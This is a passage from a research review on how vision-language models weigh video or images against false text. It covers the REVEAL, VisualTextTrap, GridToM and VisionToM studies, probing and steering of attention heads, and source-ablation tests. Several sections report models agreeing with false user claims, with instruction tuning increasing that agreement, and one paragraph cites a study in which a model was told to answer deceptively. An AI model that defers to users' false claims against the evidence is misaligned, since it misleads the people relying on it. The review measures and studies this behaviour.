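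| Expected events | The video runs backwards, skips a step or contains shuffled frames | Overruled |

The strongest evidence that models miss what a video shows, rather than letting the text overrule it, comes from camera motion. People identified the movement 98% of the time, and models 10% to 20% of the time. Sethuraman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the type of movement from a Qwen model's internal activations. It was 39.3% accurate on the vision encoder's output, where guessing would give 25%, and no more accurate on later layers. The language model therefore had little information about the movement.

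The cross-frame test is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74% to 8% when the picture was split across frames. But the split videos ran at 96 frames per second and Gemini received only 24, so if the sampling was even, it received about one of every four consecutive frames. Much of the picture may have been lost before the model processed anything. Gemini could also answer that it couldn't tell. Without that option, its accuracy fell from 80% to 40%.

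### False claims from a user

For the test of false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote plausible but false statements about 186 first-person videos. Some statements swapped the order of two events or replaced one action with a similar one, such as mincing for slicing. Others reversed a change, such as pouring milk out of a bowl instead of into it, or altered an object's colour or material. The prompt presented each statement as the observation of a user who had studied the video carefully, and the model being tested had to agree or disagree.

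The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on this test and on the two others that Sethuraman and colleagues count as overruling. A dash means they reported no score.

| | Rejects false claims | Recipe out of order | Blank video | Notices visual oddities | Notices oddities in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.6 | 94.9 | 100 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 69.1 | 8.5 | 91.3 | 30.6 |
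| GPT-5-nano | 48.1 | 24.5 | 56.3 | 78.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.0 | – | – | 68.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 56.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 15.6 | 19.3 | 2.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 26.0 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 32.5 | 3.7 |

Every scored claim was false, so a model that always agreed would get 0%, one that always disagreed would get 100%, and random guessing would get about 50%. All the models except Gemini scored below 50%, which shows a tendency to agree but not whether they had recognized that the claims were false. A model that can't tell mincing from slicing has no reason to reject a false claim about mincing, and its agreement would look the same as deference to the user. Scores on true claims would have helped to distinguish this inability from deference.

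Comparing two versions of one model gives better evidence of deference. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of the false claims before it was trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) and 29.1% afterwards. Unless tuning also made its vision worse, the extra errors came from how it treated the claim. The tuned model also attended less to the video when the prompt contained a false claim, though Sethuraman and colleagues note that this is only a correlation.

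They also argue that the assertive wording misled people. Five annotators had unanimously judged 96% of a sample of the claims to be false, yet people scored 89.6% when a confident user made them. But on a second set of claims, written by a smaller model, the annotators were unanimous on 93% and people scored 94.5%, so the wording may have had little effect.

### Recipes and expected events

The recipe test uses cooking videos whose steps the researchers reordered. A model must say which step came first, which came last, or what the whole order was. Cooking normally comes before serving, so a model that ignores the video can give an answer that is sensible but wrong. In 56% to 70% of their errors, the models gave the answer that the wording made most plausible.

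The blank-video condition tests whether a model will report that there is nothing to see, since a blank video contains no evidence to overrule. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 8.5% of the time, and its rate fell from 9.3% for 10-second videos to 1.0% for 45-second ones. GPT-5-nano's score is less certain because the February version lists it as 22.0% in one place and about 56% in another.

Sethuraman and colleagues then measured how much the video affected the first word of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer. They compared the model's predictions for a real video with those for random noise, using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. With a neutral question, the divergence was 1.98. When the question first set out an omelette recipe and then asked for the last action in the video, the divergence fell to 0.10. The model's predictions for that word were then nearly the same whether it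 received a cooking video or noise. Of the tests in REVEAL, this one is closest to giving a model a description, because the text supplies an account of events and the question is about the video.

In the tests of expected events, models misdescribe videos even without false text. In one video, a candle grows back as the wax rises, but the model describes an ordinary candle burning down. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of visual oddities, such as an inserted object or a strange tint, but only 30.6% of temporal oddities, such as shuffled frames or a missing stretch of eight seconds or more. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models were much better than smaller ones at detecting visual oddities, but no better at detecting temporal ones.

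To find out whether the models had missed the direction of time or overruled it, the researchers trained classifiers to tell forward videos from reversed ones using Qwen's activations. Accuracy was 73.1% at the vision encoder and 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model, then fell to 51.4% at layer 18, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The vision encoder had therefore captured some information about direction. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the model's expectations overrode it. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the language model had discarded a signal it rarely needed in training.

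### False text printed on the video

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces VisualTextTrap, a benchmark of 6,057 four-option questions about videos, drawn from three existing collections. For some items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote text that pointed to a wrong option, software printed it on every frame, and people checked the results. Other items had accurate text or none.

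The false text could concern four things:

- Time: how often something happened, or in what order.
- Action: a person secures wooden beams, and the text describes someone cutting metal.
- Object: the text has a cook shaping an omelette with a whisk that the cook didn't use.
- Place: people get into a car on one side, and the text gives the other.

The table shows accuracy on videos with false on-screen text, grouped by source collection. The lower rows show results from attempts to improve Qwen3-VL-8B.

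| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2 | 42.6 | 26.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7 | 38.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8 | 28.4 | 12.1 |
| – with step-by-step prompts | 29.5 | 29.0 | 12.6 |
| – with fine-tuning | 31.0 | 29.7 | 16.2 |
| – with both | 55.9 | – | 23.7 |
| – with VTHM-MoE | 77.1 | 42.6 | 52.7 |

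(The missing figure is one that the paper appears to have copied from the LLaVA-Video results by mistake.)

Guessing would score about 25%, so Qwen3-VL-8B's 12.1% on TemporalBench means the text drew it towards the wrong option. On VideoMME, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell about 15 points, from 74.1% without text to 58.8% with false text. Qwen3-VL-8B's loss is uncertain because Qi and colleagues report a fall from 42.7% to 7.1% in their appendix, but a score of 28.4% with false text in their main results. The loss was therefore either about 36 points or about 14.

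The paper's own method, VTHM-MoE, runs two copies of the vision encoder on the same frames, one specialised in reading text and the other in the scene. It subtracts one output from the other to find where they differ. A classifier uses this difference to estimate whether the text and scene conflict over time, action, object or place, and a router sends each token to one of four small networks trained on those conflicts.

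The method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with false text by 49 points on LLaVA-Video, 41 on TemporalBench and 14 on VideoMME. The training videos also came from LLaVA-Video, so the largest gain may be partly due to familiar material. The model's accuracy also improved when the text was true, so it doesn't seem to have simply learned to distrust writing. But the method depends on an encoder that reads text from the picture, so it would need changes to handle a description given separately from the video.

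### How many times did the fridge open?

In one published case, a person opens a refrigerator twice, but the on-screen text gives the count as three. VTHM-MoE classified this as a conflict about time with a score of 0.80, sent 46% of the tokens to the network for time, and answered correctly.

Suppose another model answers "three". To find out why, an experimenter could ask it the same question about the same video without the text:

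| Without the text | With the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | It counted correctly and kept its answer |
| Two | Three | It counted correctly, and the text overruled the count |
| One | Three | It miscounted, then followed the text |
| Three | Three | It miscounted, and the text may have made no difference |

A model choosing among four options will sometimes pick "two" by luck, so the experimenter should repeat the question with the options shuffled. The experimenter should also check the frames, because sampling one per second may make two quick openings look like one long one.

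Qi and colleagues made this kind of comparison using the probabilities a model gave each option. In most cases the model had been right without the text, and the text moved probability from the right answer to the wrong one. This is more direct evidence of overruling than REVEAL's test of user claims, because it shows that the model could answer from the video. Where the model had already been wrong, the text still increased its confidence in the false option. A model can therefore both miss the evidence and follow the text. Similarly, in the experiments on still images, models followed text more when they were unsure of the picture.

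Two models that accept the same wrong count could reach opposite answers about a person's belief, depending on when they place the extra event. Suppose Maria opens the fridge twice while cooking and sees a salmon there both times. She goes out, Tom moves the salmon to a cool box, and she comes back to fetch it, thinking it is still in the fridge. The false text gives the number of openings as three, but not their times. If a model places the extra opening during the cooking, its answer about her belief will still be right. If it places the extra opening after Tom moved the salmon, it will conclude that she knows the salmon has gone.

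### Writing on the screen, a user's claim and a description

The text reached the models differently in these experiments, and each route gives a model different reasons to believe it.

Models process on-screen text through the vision encoder, as part of the picture. A model that repeats false text has therefore used the video in a sense, but relied on the wrong part of it. A note on the fridge reading "salmon in the cool box" would be evidence of where the salmon is, and Maria could read it herself, but she couldn't read a caption that an editor added later. A model judging her belief has to distinguish such captions from text in the scene. VisualTextTrap doesn't test this because all its false text is added afterwards.

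A user who makes a claim also asks the model to agree or disagree. This makes the disputed fact obvious, which should help a careful model, but it can also encourage a model trained to be helpful to agree.

In the belief benchmarks, the description is background information that a model often needs, and the model is not asked to check it. The question is usually about what someone thinks, not about any one detail in the text. The model therefore has more reason to trust the text and less reason to check a particular sentence.

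For these reasons, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 78.9% on user claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 60% to 73% on printed text can't be used to estimate how often either model would resist a false description. The results show that false text can change answers about video as well as about photographs. An experimenter could compare the three ways of presenting false text directly by giving the same model one false sentence, such as "Maria opened the fridge three times", as a caption, as a user's claim and as a line in a description.

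### What the newest models still miss

The newest models make far fewer errors on simple questions, but most of their remaining errors are visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions about text and still images, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

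Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. One likely reason is that thinking longer gives a model no new evidence about a picture it has misread. The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one recent model had failed. Video adds the problem of frame sampling, which these questions don't test.

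*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern on harder questions about what a scene implies. Of 8,573 wrong first attempts by 24 models, 53% came from misperceiving something visible and 41% from failing to infer something the picture didn't show, such as an earlier event or a motive. Only 5% came from faulty logic. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), people stand around a parked aircraft whose access panels are open. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that the people were visitors, but the open panels suggest they were crew preparing the aircraft.

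*HumanSightBench* (2026), whose 2,876 questions include counting and visual tracking, also reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. None of the three benchmarks pairs its pictures with false descriptions, and scores for late-2026 models on REVEAL or VisualTextTrap are hard to find. It is therefore unclear how often false text would overrule what these models had seen correctly.

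### Which false details would change a belief

In the earlier video, Maria puts her keys in a drawer and goes upstairs. Tom then moves them to a bowl, but Maria still thinks they are in the drawer. Each row of the table gives a false statement of a kind used in these experiments, and the answer a model would give if it treated the statement as true.

| Conflict | False statement | Where Maria would think the keys are |
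|---|---|---|
| Order | Tom moved the keys in front of Maria, and then she went upstairs | Bowl |
| Action | Maria put the keys in her pocket | Pocket |
| Place | Maria put the keys in a cupboard | Cupboard |
| Count | Tom moved the keys twice while she was upstairs | Drawer |
| Object | Tom moved a phone, not the keys | Drawer |
| Attribute | The bowl is wooden | Drawer |

Order needs particular care in a belief test. The false statement about order keeps the same people, objects and actions as the video, and the keys still end up in the bowl. A model could check all of these against the video and find no mismatch, even though the changed order would make Maria's false belief true. To catch the error, the model has to establish from the frames that Maria left before Tom touched the keys.

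How well models do this depends on how the question is asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 81.4% of user claims that swapped the order of two events and 76.2% of false claims about an object's appearance. It noticed far fewer disruptions in time when it had to find them itself. A question about Maria's belief is closer to this harder case, because it doesn't prompt the model to check when she went upstairs.

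## What attention heads reveal about belief and about source preference

Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it to find out whether it failed to encode that Maria went upstairs, or encoded this but didn't use it. In most experiments on belief, they study attention heads, the small components of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. A model with 7 billion parameters has several hundred to about a thousand heads.

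### Probes and steering

The approach began with text. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the language model Mistral-7B short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. The statement that the pitcher contains oat milk is then false, but Noor believes it.

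The researchers recorded each head's output at the last position of the input, as a vector *x*. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from *x* the probability that the statement is true from Noor's point of view:

$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}}
$$

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*, and *b* is a constant. A score θ·*x* + *b* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. If the probe is accurate on new stories, a weighted sum can extract information about Noor's belief from the head's output. A second probe does the same for the facts. Noor must be wrong in some stories, because otherwise a probe that detects only the facts would look like one that detects her belief.

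Many heads in Mistral-7B encoded the facts. Most predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

Steering tests whether such information affects the model's answers. In the form that Li and colleagues used for GridToM, it shifts a head's output along the probe's weights while the model is working:

$$
x' = x + \alpha \sigma \theta
$$

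The number σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. If θ has length 1, σ is 0.2 and α is 5, the probe's score rises by 1, enough to raise an estimate of 50% to 73%. Steering always moves the probe's estimate, so the useful result is whether the model's answer changes too.

In Mistral-7B, the effect of steering depended on the direction. When Zhu and colleagues steered along the weights of the probe for the character's belief, accuracy on false beliefs hardly changed, going from 33% to 30%. Steering along a direction for statements that are true from the character's perspective but actually false raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% and lowered it on true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

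### The yellow agent's view and the full view

GridToM suits this method because its scenes can be rendered both in full and as each coloured triangle sees them. Li and colleagues trained and checked probes on two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, using the 148 samples they kept out of the test set.

Heads in the middle layers onward, but not in the first layers, distinguished the yellow agent's view from the all-seeing view. In one late head of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the four combinations of true or false belief with right or wrong inference formed separate clusters. This model gave the same answer to both stories in nearly every pair, so its heads contained distinctions that its answers didn't reflect.

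The design of the examples weakens this result. For the false-belief stories, the positive examples used a video with everything beyond the closed door masked, along with matching text, and the negative examples used the full video. A probe could tell these apart by detecting the mask. The heads evidently distinguish a limited view from a full one when the model receives one or the other, but this doesn't show that they can work out the limited view from the full video, as a person watching the scene has to do.

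Li and colleagues also found belief-sensitive heads when they probed LLaVA-NeXT-Video on MMToM-QA. They didn't steer the model there, because the benchmark lacks the matched video pairs their method needs.

The table gives accuracy on GridToM before and after steering, in percent.

| Model and input | True belief | False belief | Both stories right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, video and text | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |
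| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, video and text | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, video only | 52.2 → 53.8 | 48.6 → 52.2 | 5.2 → 18.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, video only | 50.8 → 54.4 | 48.2 → 51.2 | 0.4 → 16.4 |

The three steered figures for Qwen2-VL in the first row can't all describe the same set of answers. A model that gets 60.4% of true-belief stories and 97.4% of false-belief stories right makes errors in at most 42.2% of pairs, so it must get both right in at least 57.8%. The reported figure is 31.2%. The researchers may have chosen the steering strength separately for each column, or the table may contain a mistake. The paired score is a safer measure of Qwen2-VL's improvement than its large gain on true beliefs, and it rose by only 7.6 points.

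The other three steered scores are still below the 25% expected from guessing. But steering apparently made LLaVA-NeXT-Video change its answer between the two stories more often, and usually in the right direction. If its figures with video and text come from a single setting, it got both stories right in 22.0% of pairs and both wrong in 6.6%, whereas guessing would make the two shares equal.

Steering towards the all-seeing view helped less than steering towards the yellow agent's view. Steering worked only when its strength, α, was roughly between −50 and 50, and the models' responses deteriorated outside that range.

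### One correction for vision and one for reasoning

The same research group later built VisionToM, which steers a model with two separate corrections. Liu and colleagues tested it on EgoToM's first-person clips with 24 frames and no narration, so a misleading description can't have caused the model's errors.

For the visual correction, they altered the pixels of each video very slightly, in whatever way pushed the model hardest towards a wrong answer. With the altered videos, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy on belief questions fell from 38.9% to 22.2%. The correction for each head is the average difference between its outputs for the original and altered versions, over *S* examples:

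$$
\delta_V = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left( x_i^{\text{original}} - x_i^{\text{altered}} \right)
$$

For the reasoning correction, the researchers kept the video the same and compared each head's output for the right answer with its outputs for the wrong ones. Because wrong answers differ from one another, they grouped the wrong-answer outputs into clusters and trained a small network for each cluster to produce the shift that would bring a wrong answer's output close to that of the right one. VisionToM adds the two corrections to the most sensitive heads, 64 in the best configuration, without changing the model's weights.

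The researchers fitted the corrections on 30% of the questions and tested them on the other 70%, about 234 questions on belief and 246 on goals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with LLaVA-NeXT-Video shortened to LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen.

| Correction | LLaVA 7B, goal | LLaVA 7B, belief | Qwen 7B, belief | Qwen 72B, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 43.6 |
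| Visual only | 73.2 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning only | 72.6 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 50.9 |
| Both | 74.5 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 59.8 |
| Random direction | 62.1 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 43.6 |
| Both, reversed | 50.6 | 20.6 | 24.3 | 35.5 |

Random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the corrections made every score worse. The corrections therefore contain something specific to right answers.

### Where belief errors arise

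The visual correction alone raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's belief score by about one question, no more than a random direction did. The reasoning correction raised it by about 15 questions, and combining the two did not raise it further. On goal questions, the visual correction alone raised the score by 11.7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention to the frames matters most for goals, while belief questions need the reasoning correction.

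This suggests that LLaVA-NeXT-Video's belief errors arise mainly after it has extracted what it can from the frames. That would fit the MuMA-ToM result, where GPT-4o gained only 2.6 points when given the true actions instead of video. But three things make this conclusion less certain.

On goal questions, the reasoning correction alone scored 72.6% and the visual correction alone 73.2%, a difference of one or two questions. If they had fixed different errors, the two together should have reached about 84%. They reached 74.5%, so they probably fixed many of the same errors. A gain from the "visual" correction therefore doesn't prove that a model's mistake was visual.

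The larger Qwen model also behaved differently on belief questions, gaining 1.7 points from the visual correction alone, 7.3 from the reasoning correction alone, and 16.2 from both together. Better use of the frames seems to have helped this model once its reasoning had also improved, so its belief errors can't all have come from reasoning.

Finally, no correction can supply a frame that the model never received. With 24 frames per clip, the models received only one every 6 to 11 seconds. If C checked the oil between two frames, stronger attention to the video wouldn't help. A failed visual correction is therefore weak evidence that the model had the visual facts it needed.

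Liu and colleagues also probed the attention heads and found that those responding to the altered videos were spread across many layers and were similar for all three types of question. The heads that separated right from wrong answers were mostly in the middle layers and differed between question types, and those in later layers were less accurate. Some information about the right answer may therefore fade before the model responds. In GridToM, useful heads were found all the way to the final layers, which Li and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the grid world.

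### How much VisionToM improves belief judgement

Even with both corrections, all three models scored below the human figure of about 72% on belief questions, the two smaller ones far below it. The steered 72-billion-parameter Qwen did better than Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen3-VL, but the comparison favours it because its corrections came from about 100 belief questions in the same benchmark, with their answers, and the other two models had no such help.

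The corrections may also have picked up differences in wording between GPT-4-Turbo's right and wrong answer options. To check whether the corrections work elsewhere, Liu and colleagues applied those fitted on EgoToM to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the MMToM-QA videos, without the descriptions. The model's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 64.3% on beliefs and from 29.3% to 56.7% on goals. Corrections that depended only on EgoToM's wording would be unlikely to produce these gains.

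The transferred belief score is still below the 66.7% that a model would get by always answering "inside". The goal score rose from well below chance to a little above it. Steering could have produced both gains by changing the model's default answers. Corrections fitted on MMToM-QA itself gave 70.7% on beliefs and 62.0% on goals.

Another doubt is that, without matched false-belief questions, a better account of the scene can be mistaken for a better judgement of belief. In one published example of free-form answers, C has put a processor into a computer, and the reference answer is that C believes the assembly needs more components. Without steering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that C probably thought the computer was finished. With steering, it answered that the assembly was incomplete and needed more parts. The second answer describes the scene better, but it is about the computer rather than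 what C believes.

### Heads that favour the image or the caption

In their experiments with false captions, Hua and colleagues also used probes to examine the models' internal representations. In all four models, probes could recover both what the image showed and what the caption said after the early layers. On the Pascal VOC photographs of everyday objects, another probe detected whether the image and caption agreed, with accuracy approaching 100% in the final layers. The information needed to detect the conflict was therefore present in the models, even when their answers followed the wrong source.

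They then sorted the models' activations into clusters and checked whether these matched the images or the captions. For Qwen2.5-VL on the tiny CIFAR-100 pictures, the clusters matched the captions even when the question was about the image. On Pascal VOC, they matched whichever source the question asked about. Across models, datasets and questions, accuracy had a 0.94 correlation with how well the clusters matched the requested source. They measured this in the last layer, just before the answer, where a strong correlation is less surprising.

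To find heads that influence the choice of source, the researchers multiplied the output of one head at a time by factors from −10 to 10. They searched with 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC and tested the best heads on other datasets. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy when a single head's output is multiplied by 10.

| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, image | Pascal VOC, caption | CIFAR-10, image | CIFAR-10, caption |
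|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router head (layer 11) | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image head (layer 19) | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption head (layer 13) | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

The image head pushes the model towards the image, and the caption head towards the caption, whatever the question. The router head strengthens whichever source the question names. Each head only partly controls which source the model follows. Even with the image head amplified, Qwen2.5-VL named the object in a CIFAR-10 picture less than half the time when the caption contradicted it.

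Neither kind of head offers a simple way to improve answers to belief questions. Amplifying an image head might protect a model from a false statement about where Tom put the keys, but it could also make the model neglect the description's list of what is in a closed cabinet. The router head responds to an explicit request for the image or the caption, but a question about what Maria thinks doesn't mention either.

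*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports heads with a much larger effect. The experiment with false object counts used only pictures that a model had already counted correctly, and asked it to describe, for example, four waterlilies when there were three. In three models of about 7 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the outputs of three or ten heads with their averages. The share of responses that repeated the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the share that gave the true number rose from 31–46% to 71–78%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers made little difference.

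Disabling the same heads in Qwen2-VL also reduced the share of responses that accepted the false colour from 80% to 20%. Many of these heads were in the first layer. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which use the same language model with different vision components, shared half of their ten most important heads. The copying therefore seems to come largely from the language model.

This is good evidence that text can override what a model has seen, because the models could count the objects when asked directly. But the false number came in an instruction to describe the objects, which probably made the models more likely to repeat it than if it had come in a background description. Disabling the heads didn't stop useful copying. On a task that required the models to repeat a true sentence about a picture, two models scored as before and Qwen2-VL fell from 100% to 96%.

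### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten open-weight models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The pictures conflicted with what the models had learned about the objects, and no captions were involved. Probes detected the colour about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". Likewise, a probe that detects the yellow agent's limited view in GridToM might be little evidence that the model will use that information.

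To find out what the models did use, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer with those from a picture of an ordinary yellow banana. Replacing them at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the colour in the original picture to the usual colour. Replacing them only at the last position changed 0% to 1%, because the visual information was spread over the positions that held the image. The probes in GridToM and VisionToM used activations from the last position, so they may have missed visual information at other positions.

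Steering improved these models only slightly. Three of them gained between 1.4 and 3.8 points at their best settings, and the largest gain amounts to about 11 of 293 pictures.

Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to which parts of a model to steer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and studied a probe for truth in its activations. They broke the activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the answer. Removing sets of features from both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers. Removing features important only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

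*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the positions that contained objects, but those positions no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, the same positions did influence the answer, although a probe could barely recover the count from them.

This matters for GridToM and VisionToM because both methods choose heads by probe accuracy. They may steer heads that have little effect on the answer and miss others that have more. A small gain from steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information it needs to judge a belief. Outside researchers also can't check the leading closed models this way, because doing so requires access to their internal activations.

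## Tests of whether an answer comes from the video or the description

Researchers can also test which source a model relies on without looking inside it. They can remove a source, keep only questions that one particular source answers, change what the text says, or calculate how much each part of the input contributed. Most of these tests come from research on general questions about images and videos, and few researchers have applied them to beliefs.

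### Removing a source

In *MM-CoT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a text-only control to check that their questions required vision. Each of the benchmark's 2,100 video questions offers five short chains of events, only one of which both matches the video and makes causal sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the video.

| | With video | Without video |
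|---|---|---|
| People | 82.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 19.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 1.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't answer these questions from language alone. The video clearly affects the scores, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Choosing one of five chains at random would score about 20%, and a reader without the video could do better by ruling out chains that make no causal sense. Missing information alone therefore can't explain scores of 0% to 4%. The wrong chains may have seemed more plausible than the right one, the scoring may have been stricter than a simple choice among five, or the models and people may have declined to answer. GPT-5's score with the video was also no better than guessing, so its 19-point drop is weak evidence that it understood the videos.

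Newer models may refuse to answer when the image is blank. *To See or To Please* (2026) blanked the images in existing benchmarks and sorted each image-question pair into one of four types of behaviour. It classed 47.8% of the pairs as robust refusals, and 93% to 98% for Qwen3-VL models. Refusing is sensible when the image is blank, but a scoring program that counts refusals as wrong will give the model a lower score than a model that guesses.

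Models that answer when part of the input is missing may not guess evenly among the options. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues, 2024) tested three video models with the video, the question or the answer options blanked. Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA strongly favoured the second option and largely ignored the later ones, while SeViLA's choices on one dataset stayed close to even. If the right answer came second in 30% of a set of five-option questions, a model that always chose the second option would score 30% without using the video or the description. Shuffling the options and repeating the question removes most of this problem.

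Researchers can also remove the video while they are still writing a benchmark. For a test of beliefs and emotions in videos of social situations, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AffToM*, gave each draft question to a language model without the video and measured how evenly it spread its probability over the options:

$$
S = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i
$$

Here *n* is the number of options and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. With four options at 25% each, *S* is 1. If one option gets 70% and the others 10% each, *S* is 0.68, which suggests that the wording favours one answer. But *S* does not depend on which option is right, so it is also low when a question misleads a text-only model into favouring a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues averaged *S* with a rating of the question's quality, so a well-written question could pass with a fairly low *S*.

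### The gain from having both sources

The simplest summary of a source-removal experiment is the gain from having both sources over having only the better one:

$$
G = A_{\text{both}} - \max(A_{\text{text}}, A_{\text{video}})
$$

*A* is accuracy in each condition. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 52% right from the description, 61% from the video and 74% from both. Its gain is 13 points over the video-only score. Comparing the combined score with the text-only score would give 22 points, but a model could get 9 of those points by using the video alone.

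As with the separate scores, a model can have a positive gain without fusing the sources, or a gain of zero without ignoring either one.

*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case involving beliefs. Its 6,327 questions about 94 recent films ask, for example, how one character's trust in another has changed. The answers are open-ended, and another model checks each one against a list of required claims. Recall is the share of those claims that the answer contains. Qwen3.6 had a recall of 14.9% from the subtitles, 8.6% from silent video at one frame every five seconds, and 27.9% from both. Adding the video to the subtitles therefore produced a gain of 13.0 points.

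These figures are better evidence of fusion than most gains. If the model had made only claims it could also make from one source alone, its recall with both could have been at most 23.5%, the sum of the two separate scores. The extra claims probably came from connecting the sources, since silent frames show faces without names and subtitles give the dialogue without the actions. Having both sources may instead have helped the model recognise the film and recall its plot from training. The researchers chose films from 2023 or later to make this less likely.

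More information doesn't always help. When Shaar and colleagues gave Qwen3.8 both the subtitles and written captions of the video, its recall fell from 15.7% to 9.9%.

### Questions that one source is known to answer

Removing a source from a whole benchmark doesn't show which questions needed it. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested each question separately, using still images with captions. One model wrote each question and its four options. A model then answered the question from the image alone, from the caption alone and from both. The researchers kept it as a visual question only if the model was right with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. For questions about the text, they swapped the roles of the image and the caption.

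One question asks the colour of a flag in a painting. The caption describes the scene from Greek mythology but not the flag. A filter rejected 74.5% of the candidate questions. Two people then checked 250 of the remaining questions and judged that at least 96.8% could be answered from only the intended source.

To measure distraction, Zhou and colleagues took the visual questions that a model answered correctly from the image alone, added the irrelevant caption, and counted how many answers became wrong. Among seven open-weight models, the rate ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A person also wrote 125 captions that mentioned wrong options without revealing the answer. These distracted the open models 27.4% of the time on average, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash (only about 10 answers) and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 (only about 14).

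Models that were worse at answering from a source alone were also more easily distracted from it. The researchers fitted a straight line to results from all seven models:

$$
\text{distraction} \approx 27 - 0.26 \times \text{accuracy from that source alone}
$$

A model with 90% accuracy would be distracted about 4% of the time, and one with 50% accuracy about 14%. Reducing the image resolution made the same model more distractible, which supports the link between lower accuracy and greater distraction.

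Lucky guesses may explain some of the reversals. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 46% of the visual questions right from the image. If it knew 28% of the answers and guessed the rest, 18 of every 46 correct answers would be lucky guesses, and almost any change to the prompt could reverse those. The captions' content must matter too, because replacing them with filler of the same length made reversals less common. An experimenter could reduce the effect of luck by counting only questions that a model answers correctly several times with the options in different orders.

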